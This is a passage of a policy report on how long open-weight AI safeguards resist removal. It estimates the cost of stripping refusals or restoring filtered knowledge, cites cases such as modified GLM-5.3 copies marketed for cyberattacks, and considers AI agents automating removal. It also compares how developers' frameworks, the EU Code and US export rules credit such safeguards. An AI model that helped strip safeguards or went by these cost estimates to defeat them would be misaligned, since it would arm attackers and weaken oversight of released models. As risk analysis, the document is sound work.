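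Safeguards on larger models have lasted only slightly longer. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, were online within days of its release. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Hugging Face user was advertising an "unrestricted" version by 11 November.

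People download these copies in large numbers, but nobody knows how many people do so. The removal program's creator told the Financial Times that users had made more than 3,500 models with it, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 43.1 million downloads of 8,608 modified models up to September 2025, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, report an average of 15,461 downloads across 11,598 models, or about 179 million in total. The two studies selected models differently, which may explain much of the gap. Sokhansanj also warns that one person may download the same model many times, for example whenever they rent a new machine.

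Takedowns have had limited effect. In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the user who made it had marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found another stripped version from the same user still on the site a month later.

However, a shared copy is useful only to people who can run it. About 41 per cent of the models that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home computers. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which most people would have to rent. Publishing a stripped copy therefore ends the protected period for almost everyone if the model is small, but only for people with some money and technical ability if it is very large.

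### Falling costs

A removal cost that is too high for an attacker on the day of release may be affordable a few years later. Call the cost on the day of release *C₀* and suppose that it falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years it is *C₀* / *gᵗ*. The protected period against an attacker with a budget of *B* ends when the cost has fallen to *B*, so:

*T* = ln(*C₀* / *B*) / ln(*g*)

The choice of *g* makes a great difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing power a dollar can buy grows by about 1.4 times a year. It also estimates that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about three times a year. Multiplying the two gives a combined decline of 4.2 times a year. For an attacker with $10,000, the formula gives these protected periods:

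| Removal cost at release | Cost falls 1.4 times a year | Cost falls 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | None | None |
| $27,000 | 3 years | 8 months |
| $740,000 | Nearly 13 years | 3 years |
| $7.4 million | Nearly 20 years | 4.6 years |

The $200 row shows roughly the computing cost of the attack that Deep Ignorance's filtered 7-billion-parameter models withstood, assuming a fairly high rent of $6 per chip-hour. Removal could therefore cost more, but even a computing cost 50 times as high would only just reach the attacker's budget on the first day.

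#### Would a larger model cost more to attack?

The most dangerous models are probably much larger than 7 billion parameters. One simple way to extend the estimate is to assume that the removal cost follows a power law:

*C* = *C₀*(*N* / *N₀*)*ᵏ*

Here *C₀* is the removal cost measured on a model with *N₀* parameters, *C* is the estimated cost for a model with *N* parameters, and *k* describes how quickly the cost grows with the number of parameters. *C* then replaces *C₀* in the formula for the protected period.

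The cost starts at $200 for a 7-billion-parameter model. If *k* is 1, it rises to $2,000 at 70 billion parameters and $20,000 at 700 billion. If *k* is 2, it rises to $20,000 and $2 million at those sizes. Three years of protection under the faster decline requires a cost of $740,000, which a 700-billion-parameter model would reach with a *k* of about 1.8 and a 70-billion-parameter model with a *k* of about 3.6. The slower decline requires $27,000, which lowers those values of *k* to 1.1 and 2.1.

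A value of 1 is a natural starting point, since the computing needed per token is roughly proportional to model size. *k* would be higher only if larger models needed more text to relearn the missing subject. They seem at least as likely to need less, since they tend to learn more from each example and can fill gaps from neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi's defence gives some reason to hope for a higher value, because its advantage over plain filtering grew with model size. But that comparison doesn't give a value for *k*, and extrapolating from their small models to one hundreds of times larger would be little better than guessing.

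#### Two costs that fall at different rates

The 4.2 figure combines the cost of altering the published weights with the cost of training a similar model from scratch, without any safeguard. An attacker needs to do only one of these and would choose the cheaper, so the cost of training a similar model limits how much protection any safeguard can give.

Better training methods lower that ceiling directly, but they don't necessarily make it cheaper to alter existing weights. Developers can use a more efficient design in a new model, while an attacker altering last year's model is stuck with its design. Cheaper chips help in both cases. A more careful estimate would therefore use about 1.4 for altering the weights and 4.2 for building a rival, and take whichever period is shorter.

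Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences with 40 billion parameters, cost about $10 million to train. Suppose a model with the same training cost has a safeguard that costs $740,000 to remove. An attacker with $10,000 could afford to remove the safeguard after nearly 13 years, but could afford to train a rival model after about 4.8 years. The protected period is therefore about 4.8 years, longer than the 3 years in the table's last column but much shorter than the 13 years in the column beside it.

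In this example, any removal cost above about $50,000 gives the same 4.8 years of protection, because the attacker would train a rival model before they could afford to remove the safeguard. A developer who spent heavily to raise the removal cost from $50,000 to $740,000 would gain no extra protection against this attacker. The higher removal cost would still matter against someone with a larger budget who wanted the model sooner.

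Training methods may also be improving faster than threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. If chips improve at the same rate as before, the cost of a rival would fall by a factor of 8.4 each year, and the protected period in the example would shrink to about 3.2 years.

No similar yearly estimate exists for the cost of altering fixed weights, and 1.4 should probably be treated as a minimum because attackers can also find better methods or data. Vonk reports that Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals with about 2,200 hours of chip time, costing roughly $4,400, and estimated that a team with previous experience would need only about 600 hours, or $1,200. Those figures concern trained refusals, so they can't be compared with the $200 for filtered data. But they show that practice alone can cut a removal cost by a factor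 of 3.7 with the same model and chips. If chips were the only other source of savings, a reduction of that size would shorten any protected period in the formula by almost four years.

Removal costs also don't tend to fall smoothly from year to year. They may barely change for two years and then drop sharply in a week, when somebody publishes a program or a good set of training documents. The formula is useful for checking whether a claimed protected period is plausible, but a regulator shouldn't use it to set an expiry date to the nearest month.

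### When AI does the engineering

A safeguard that meets the draft rating proposed earlier, by withstanding 400 hours of work by experienced engineers, would protect a model mainly because such engineers are scarce and expensive. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, could weaken that protection. An attacker might be able to give an agent the goal, a computing budget and a way to measure progress, and let it run.

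Suppose engineers cost $100 an hour and the attack also needs $10,000 for data and computing, so that the 400 hours of work bring the total to $50,000. If an agent can do nine-tenths of the work at $5 an hour, labour costs $5,800 and the total falls to $15,800. Two engineers working normal weeks would need five weeks, while one agent running day and night would finish its 360 hours in 15 days. Several agents trying different settings at once could finish sooner. These prices are invented, and an agent that made poor choices might need far more hours than a person, but it is hard to dispute that agents would tend to make the attack cheaper and faster.

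Access to help is perhaps a bigger part of the change than money. A small group with a violent aim may be unable to hire a machine-learning engineer at any price, because most would refuse and some would call the police. An agent stripped of its safeguards would not refuse or report the group. Each capable model that someone strips could therefore make the next one easier to strip.

Safeguard removal also seems well suited to agents because a computer can check much of the result. An agent can count how often the altered model refuses, or score it on a public quiz, and try again without waiting for a person. Checking whether a model gives correct advice about a real weapon is much harder, so agents may be better at removing refusals than at confirming they have fully restored dangerous knowledge.

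The evidence so far is indirect. Anyone can now remove refusals with ordinary software, which has already made expertise much less important. Kawin Ethayarajh, a professor of applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removal used to take "a more informed and persistent actor" but is now much easier for the average person. No equivalent software exists for a model that never learned the dangerous subject. Somebody still has to find suitable documents, prepare them and work out how to train on them, but agents could take over this sort of work.

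Agents already need very little supervision for some comparable jobs. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack with 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing. Vonk puts the cost at $20.40. Retraining a model is a different task, but it also involves long stretches of trial and error with a clear test of success.

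An attacker could get this help without using a company's servers, where the provider might refuse or notice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5, which runs only on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, scored 66.4 per cent. Privately run agents are therefore about as good at this kind of work as most hosted ones.

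The skilled hours measured in a durability test therefore go out of date. If the team worked by hand or with last year's assistants, its result overstates the time the same job takes today. Chip-hours and data costs are less affected, because an agent still has to pay for them.

### Switching to another model

An attacker can switch from a well-protected model to another, much as some people who misused painkillers switched to other opioids when manufacturers made the pills harder to crush. The protected period therefore ends when the safeguard fails or when an equally useful model without a comparable safeguard appears, whichever happens first.

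Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how little a safeguard may protect even on its first day. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to raise the limit of what freely available models could do. It also trained a version without these cuts and tested both on exploiting real software flaws. Constantin gives the results of that in-house test:

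| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered Moonshot's score by 9.5 points. But anyone could already get 85.7 per cent from DeepSeek's model, so even before anyone tried to undo the cuts, they could deny attackers at most 4.8 points, about half of the apparent benefit.

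The cuts were also modest. The released model solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, perhaps because a model that is very good at programming can work out much of hacking. It still scored below the best open alternative, so Moonshot achieved its stated aim on this test.

New alternatives to a safeguarded model arrive quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai launched the stronger GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. Even if GLM-5.2 had contained a perfect safeguard against help with hacking, an attacker could have waited about ten weeks and used GLM-5.3 instead. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026)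 reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

GLM-5.3 also came close to matching Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview in August 2026, well before the spring of 2027, when earlier trends suggested an open model might match it. On a test of building complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

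The size of the remaining gap depends on the test. Vonk notes that CAISI found GLM-5.3 clearly weaker than the best American models and about four months behind on a combined measure of hacking ability. Anthropic also sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones. But a four-month lag would still be short compared with a safeguard said to last for years.

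Frequent alternatives make extra durability much less valuable. Suppose that unprotected models of similar ability appear at random, with an average wait of six months. A safeguard that would last *L* months then gives an average protected period of:

6 × (1 − *e*^(−*L*/6)) months

A safeguard that lasts 6 months protects for 3.8 months on average, one that lasts 12 months protects for 5.2, and one that lasts 3 years protects for just under 6. Raising the claimed durability from 6 months to 3 years therefore adds only about two months of real protection.

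That calculation assumes that other developers do nothing similar. If every developer of capable open models filtered out the same subject, an attacker could not switch to an unfiltered one, and a long-lasting filter would be worth far more. But a single developer that declined could end the protection for all of them. Substitution also matters less in fields with few capable models. Hacking ability seems to improve along with general programming ability, so most strong new models are potential substitutes, but a specialised biological model may have only a few close rivals.

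### Small obstacles

One reply is that attackers face more than computing costs. They also have to learn that a model without the safeguard exists, find a good one, get it running, and then do whatever the model can't do for them. Many people give up over much smaller inconveniences, so a safeguard might keep deterring them long after experts have learned to remove it.

Some evidence supports this. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models, so people who wanted one usually had to download and run it themselves. 10a Labs found that projects multiplied when models stripped of their safeguards became easier to download, which suggests that this work puts people off.

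Stripped models can also perform worse than the originals. Hadley writes that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain and often damages their performance. A person who can't tell a damaged copy from a good one may waste a lot of time.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, a capable open model whose weights had come out more than a month earlier. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. But the lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence, because investigators often can't tell which model someone used, and a serious attack can take longer than a month to prepare.

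Other evidence suggests that the remaining obstacles are becoming easier to overcome. Anthropic's stripped version of GLM-5.3 refused only 2 to 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 per cent, and did no worse on science questions. This doesn't refute Hadley's general point, but it shows that someone with some skill and a few thousand dollars can avoid the damage, and other people can then use the undamaged copy.

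Users also don't always need to run the model themselves anymore. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* describes Venice.ai, a company that sells access to uncensored models over the internet. The paper also found 110 software projects with links to the messaging service Telegram, some of which let people use a stripped model through chat messages. These services remove most of the technical work, although a commercial provider could in principle monitor its customers.

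A few people with violent aims do seem to have tried such models. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremists, found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research attacking a building in the United States with explosives. The claim may be a boast, and one anecdote can't show how many others gave up, but it does show that at least some extremists know such models exist.

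How much a removal cost deters people also depends on their other expenses, so a cost that deters most misuse may do little to deter the most harmful kinds. A cost of $10,000 would probably stop a petty fraudster who hopes to make $2,000. For someone who has already committed $1 million to a laboratory, equipment and staff for a biological weapon, it would raise total costs by only 1 per cent.

Small obstacles should last longest when casual users have nothing useful to download. With a filtered model, they must wait until somebody retrains it well and publishes the result. With ordinary refusal training, the wait has recently been between 90 minutes and a few weeks. There is no comparable record for filtered models. Moonshot's figures suggest that attackers who want help with hacking may not bother to retrain one while a rival model scores higher.

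## How developers and their frameworks treat removable safeguards

Developers rarely state how much credit they give a removable safeguard, but it usually depends on which version of the model they test. A developer that tests its hosted service credits both the model's refusals and the filters around the model. If it instead tests a model it has trained to be as dangerous as possible, it credits only the safeguards that survive that training.

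The choice can determine whether a model passes. The table uses the model from earlier examples, which scores 4 for effective danger with its refusals in place and 76 without them. The other two scores are invented.

| Version tested | Danger score | Protections that receive credit |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with filters | 1 | Filters, refusals and missing knowledge |
| Downloadable weights, unaltered | 4 | Refusals and missing knowledge |
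| Weights with the refusals removed | 76 | Missing knowledge |
| Weights trained to be as dangerous as possible | 85 | Only what the training fails to undo |

With a release limit of 50, the model passes if the developer tests either of the first two versions and fails if the developer tests either of the other two.

### OpenAI's worst-case test for gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to make its gpt-oss models as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity before releasing them in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this malicious fine-tuning.

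For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. The model could browse the web while it worked. For cybersecurity, the team trained the model to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

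The biology test therefore combined extra training with access to outside documents. That combination defeated every defence tested in Deep Ignorance, including filtered training data, so it is a demanding test for a safeguard that relies on the model lacking knowledge.

The altered gpt-oss models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below the "High" capability level in both subjects. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's policy on severe risks calls for stronger safeguards. The altered models might have been slightly more capable in biology than other companies' open-weight models, but they did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI reports that these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

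The comparison with o3 sets a fixed limit, and the comparison with open models measures marginal risk. Because gpt-oss did acceptably on both after malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI never had to decide how much credit to give the model's refusals. The study gives no rule for the harder case of a model that fails after such fine-tuning but has a safeguard that might delay removal for a year.

A worst-case test can credit durable safeguards. If OpenAI's training had failed to restore knowledge of a subject filtered out of the original data, the altered model would have scored low and the filter would have received credit. Refusals receive none because this kind of training removes them easily. But a low score is good evidence of durability only if the developer tried hard to remove the safeguard, and a developer that wants to publish has some reason to stop trying early.

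OpenAI has far more expertise and computing power than most attackers. Its result is closest to what a well-funded organisation or a state could achieve, and a small group with $10,000 would probably achieve less. But the developer should still assume that every attacker could reach the stronger attacker's result, unless it has evidence that well-funded teams would keep their modified copies private.

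Comparisons with rival models need similar care, because attackers can fine-tune those too. Suppose the new model scores 85 after malicious fine-tuning, and the best existing open model scores 60 with only its refusals removed but would score 75 after the same fine-tuning. The new release then adds 10 points, not 25. A developer that fine-tunes only its own model will overstate the marginal risk, though this is safer than understating it.

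The open models that developers use for comparison have also become much more capable since 2025. By August 2026, the open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on one hacking test. A developer that repeated OpenAI's study now could truthfully report that its model was no more dangerous than the best open model, yet that model might still be far more dangerous than gpt-oss was.

### Thinking Machines and the world around the model

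Thinking Machines Lab applied a similar test to Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open-weight models it released in mid-2026. The company ran its own safety evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities.

The internal evaluations covered weapons and hacking, other kinds of misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. In the weapons and hacking tests, the company checked whether the models had dangerous knowledge and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. Among the outside testers, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI tested general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users.

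The models performed much like other open-weight models on all three internal tracks. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models posed.

Its position is stricter than a plain comparison of scores, because it considers it important but insufficient to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It also considered whether Inkling's image and audio handling, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. A model that scores no higher than its rivals can still reach more attackers, for example because it runs on a cheaper computer. A safeguard's value against casual users depends on such differences in ease of use and access, which a test of maximum capability does not measure.

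If the company judges that the outside world is not ready for a release, it can start with monitored access through its own servers, fine-tuning that it hosts, or access for vetted defenders, and widen access later. The general rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.

A durable safeguard could earn credit in Thinking Machines' process by giving defenders more time to prepare. But the company gives no formula for this credit and no threshold for readiness, so outsiders can't predict how much a longer-lasting safeguard would help a future model through the process. The company also considers the most promising built-in safeguards, which remove specialised dangerous knowledge by curating the training data or altering the model afterwards, an active research question and not an established solution.

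Inkling was a fairly easy case because neither model was among the most capable available. The readiness test will matter more when the company has a model clearly more capable than competing open models.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is more explicit about procedure. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each area, so a model with a modest overall ranking can still face the strictest conditions because of one dangerous skill.

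The fullest account of the conditions comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*:

| Tier | Position within a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary risk assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, testing without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
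| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Red-line analysis must show a documented safety margin |

The frontier here means the leading closed models, available only through their developers' services. A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. According to ChinaTechNews, L3 releases also need the ethics committee's approval.

#### What the guardrail test leaves in place

DeepSeek tests models without the filters that run on its own servers. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model intended for open release must undergo this test in all four areas. TechNode and ChinaTechNews agree, but 程 lists the test only among the conditions for L2.

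Removing the filters leaves the model's trained refusals intact. These accounts describe no test in which DeepSeek fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals or restore missing knowledge. Unless DeepSeek also does this, it is testing the version that scores 4 in the opening table and giving the refusals full credit. Testing without the filters is still better than testing the hosted service, and it would expose a model that depended entirely on outside filters. But an attacker who downloads the weights can also remove the refusals, often within minutes.

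DeepSeek's evaluators address three questions in turn: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 explains that DeepSeek distinguishes between models that can deceive and models that also tend to. This distinction makes sense for a hosted model. But anyone can fine-tune a model with published weights to change its inclinations, so lowering its risk score for good inclinations gives credit for a removable safeguard.

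The treatment of inclinations could change a model's tier, because 刘 describes L1 in terms of capability and 程 in terms of assessed risk. Suppose the example model answers 80 per cent of hazardous questions correctly, the strongest open model 63 per cent and the frontier 90 per cent. The example model belongs in L2 when compared by capability. But it scores 4 with its refusals in place, so a comparison by risk could put it in L1, where it would avoid the red-line analysis and the committee.

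Filtering training data could have the same effect, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Moonshot's cuts to the training data lowered the model's score on the company's hacking test from just above that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the best rival open model in the comparison, to just below it. If DeepSeek's tiers had applied and this test had determined the tier, the cuts would have moved the model from L2 or L3 to L1. Whether the model deserved the lower tier would depend on how hard the missing skills were to restore, which a test without fine-tuning can't measure.

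#### Measures that still work after release

At L2, DeepSeek is to prefer mitigations that remain effective once the weights are public. This comes close to a rule for crediting durability, but it does not specify how long a protection must last or against whom.

程 also lists the protections that DeepSeek uses, and they differ greatly in how well they would meet this preference:

| Protection | Does it still work after release? |
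|---|---|
| Reviewing, cleaning and filtering training data | Possibly for a long time, if the filter removes a whole dangerous subject |
| Training the model to behave safely | Yes for users who don't tamper, but others can usually remove it quickly |
| Filters on DeepSeek's servers | No, except for people who keep using the hosted service |
| Licence and acceptable-use terms | Only for people who obey them |
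| Monitoring reports and research after release | It can reveal problems but can't withdraw the weights |

The judgements in the right-hand column rest on the durability research described earlier. Data cleaning is rated highest, but developers clean training data for many reasons, and removing spam or illegal content would not keep a model from learning virology. The licence is probably the weakest item. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Any limits on harmful uses would therefore have to come from separate terms, which DeepSeek could hardly enforce against an anonymous downloader.

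#### The undefined safety margin

For L3, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the red-line analysis shows a margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has documented that margin internally. 程 points out that the policy defers the question of how to quantify the margin. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full margin analyses.

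The margin depends on how much credit the safeguard gets. If the red line is at 50 on the danger scale, the example model is 46 points under it with full credit for its refusals, 10 points under with half credit and 26 points over with none. Two careful experts could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether there is any margin.

The lower tiers have a different weakness because their boundaries move as new models are released. If the best open model scores 60 and the frontier is at 90, a new model at 76 belongs in L2. Once DeepSeek has published that model, its next one could score 75 and qualify for L1. This is the "boiling frog" problem again. DeepSeek at least partly addresses it by requiring assessors to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, along with severity, likelihood and the sources of uncertainty. But the accounts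 of the policy give no level of cumulative risk that would stop a release whose marginal risk looked small.

#### Who decides

If DeepSeek considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability among the company's options. The last option could encourage DeepSeek to develop better filtering, although the company would need a fine-tuning test to know whether the capability was gone.

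The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be organisationally independent of those that manage releases. Even so, some of the people who approve a release will come from departments that want it to happen.

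In each model's public documentation, DeepSeek also plans to list the risks it assessed, summarize the results and give its reasons for publishing. This could be more useful than the tiers, as long as DeepSeek specifies in the summary which version of the model the evaluators tested.

### Anthropic's case for mandatory testing

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so its position on open weights concerns what other developers should have to do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out that position in a post Anthropic published in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

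Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little to prevent attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But Amodei argued that open models can carry a higher risk than closed ones, because developers can't easily guard or monitor them and can't withdraw them.

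Amodei proposes requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempting less capable ones. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and the model's alignment. Amodei would use the results to judge whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it, rather than decide this in advance.

This leaves room for a built-in safeguard to earn credit. Amodei mentions promising methods for making open models safer, including research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training. But in the post, he does not specify whether testers should remove a model's refusals first, how much they should spend on the attempt, or how long a safeguard would have to last. Those details would determine how strict mandatory testing was in practice. When Anthropic later examined GLM-5.3, it removed the model's refusals, which suggests its researchers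 would give ordinary refusal training little credit.

Amodei's remarks on biology imply a high standard for delay. He worries that capable models might help people weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly, while preparing defences would take several years at best. If preparation takes three years and defenders get six months' warning, a safeguard must hold for more than two and a half years. Few safeguards could provide that much delay while new open models without comparable protection keep appearing every few months.

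The companies that signed an open letter supporting open weights were more optimistic about defence. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic competes with open models, so readers may reasonably discount its view of them somewhat. The proposal to settle the question by testing is easier to accept, because it would apply to Anthropic's models too.

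### Frameworks built around secret weights

Most of the large developers' safety policies start from the problem of protecting a model that the company intends to keep on its own servers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve of these policies, including those of Meta and Google DeepMind. The policies typically set capability thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to protect the weights against theft and add measures that limit access to the model or change its behaviour.

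A hosted model's refusals and filters are reliable only while its weights stay secret. In the first edition of its framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind justified guarding the weights on the grounds that anyone who obtained them might be able to remove the safeguards. The same reasoning applies to weights that a company publishes, as Google does with its Gemma models, so a framework that treats stolen weights as unprotected has little basis for assuming that safeguards will protect published ones.

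Meta's February 2025 framework relied more on judgement. Meta would keep a model with "high" risk inside the company and could release it once mitigations had reduced the risk to "moderate". A removable safeguard might therefore determine whether Meta released a model. How much credit the safeguard received would depend on whether Meta measured the remaining risk before or after someone tampered with the model. Meta's public reports up to mid-2025 gave no sign that it tested models after tampering.

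Such gaps are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks and found many of their commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54 per cent. The low scores may partly reflect how new the field is, since the assessment compares AI developers with industries that have managed risk for decades.

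### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) has the clearest requirement that safeguards withstand tampering. Developers of general-purpose AI models can follow the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though this isn't conclusive proof. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign in 2025, while Meta refused. The Code therefore sets a more demanding standard for Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models, than a general promise to release models responsibly would.

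The Code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must identify the serious risks, test the model, estimate how large each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. They must also report their assessment and their protections to the EU's AI Office before placing the model on the market.

The Code's fifth commitment requires developers to use appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's life. Under the detailed measure, these mitigations must be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (using cleverly written prompts to get past a model's refusals). Developers must also take into account how they plan to release and distribute the model. A filter on the company's servers might be robust enough for a hosted model, but would be hard to defend as the main protection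 for weights that anyone can download.

The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the mitigations, including the possibility that someone will circumvent or disable them. DeepSeek's L3 margin is similar, but the Code gives more specific reasons for having one.

Neither requirement specifies an attacker's budget or a protected period, so "sufficiently robust" could mean withstanding 300 steps of fine-tuning or 10,000. A developer could argue that refusals are sufficient for a model of moderate capability because most users never tamper with them. The AI Office could reply that one person who does can share the modified model with everyone else. The Code's wording supports either argument, so how strict the rule is will depend on what the AI Office accepts.

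The Code's security rules require developers to protect a model against theft until they make its weights public or securely delete them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This marginal-risk test makes sense if the public model is better at everything, but it is less clear how it applies when the public model is stronger overall and its developer filtered out dangerous biology knowledge. A weaker private model that kept this knowledge could still be worth stealing, so developers should probably compare models separately on each dangerous capability, as DeepSeek does with its tiers.

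### Three ways of giving credit

The policies differ more in their assumptions about what an attacker will do to the model than in their stated aims. The table sorts them by how much they would credit trained refusals in an open-weight release.

| Policy | Condition of the safeguard in the assessment | Effect on release | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Developer tries to defeat it and add dangerous skills | Worst case must compare acceptably with existing models | None |
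| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Developer looks for worst-case capabilities by fine-tuning | Must add no material risk, and the outside world must be ready | None in the worst-case study |
| DeepSeek | Service filters off, refusals apparently intact | Depends on tier, with a documented margin at L3 | Unstated |
| Meta, 2025 framework | Mitigations may count towards the remaining risk | "High" risk must fall to "moderate" | Unstated |
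| EU Code of Practice | Must be robust against fine-tuning attacks | Remaining risk must be acceptable, with a margin | By rule, but without a figure |

Anthropic's proposal does not fit any of these groups because it leaves the treatment of safeguards to tests that nobody has yet specified. Google DeepMind's explanation for guarding its weights suggests giving removable safeguards no credit, but it covers only why stolen weights are dangerous and does not set a rule for open releases.

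DeepSeek is the hardest to classify. It prefers lasting measures at L2, and a developer that followed this rule would choose data filtering over a server-side filter. But the preference affects which protections DeepSeek uses, while how much they lower the assessed risk remains a matter of judgement. A safeguard that lasts a week and one that lasts three years could both satisfy the preference.

The worst-case tests are more predictable, at least for refusals, but they produce only a single score for the altered model, regardless of how much effort the alteration took. If developers also published how much effort it took to remove the safeguards, decision-makers would have some basis for giving more credit to models that were harder to alter.

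## How export rules treat removable protections

A company's release policy binds only that company, but a government can use export controls to forbid a transfer until the exporter has permission. It could therefore, in principle, require a durable safeguard before a company releases a model. The United States has not done this for open weights, because its export rules mostly stop applying to software once anyone can download it. But in June 2026 it used those rules against two models that Anthropic hosted on its own servers, after somebody found a way around their guardrails.

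### Controlled items, licences and published technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It lists sensitive items under Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's ECCN, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular product.

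An item can count as an export without leaving the country. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law may treat this as an export to China, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

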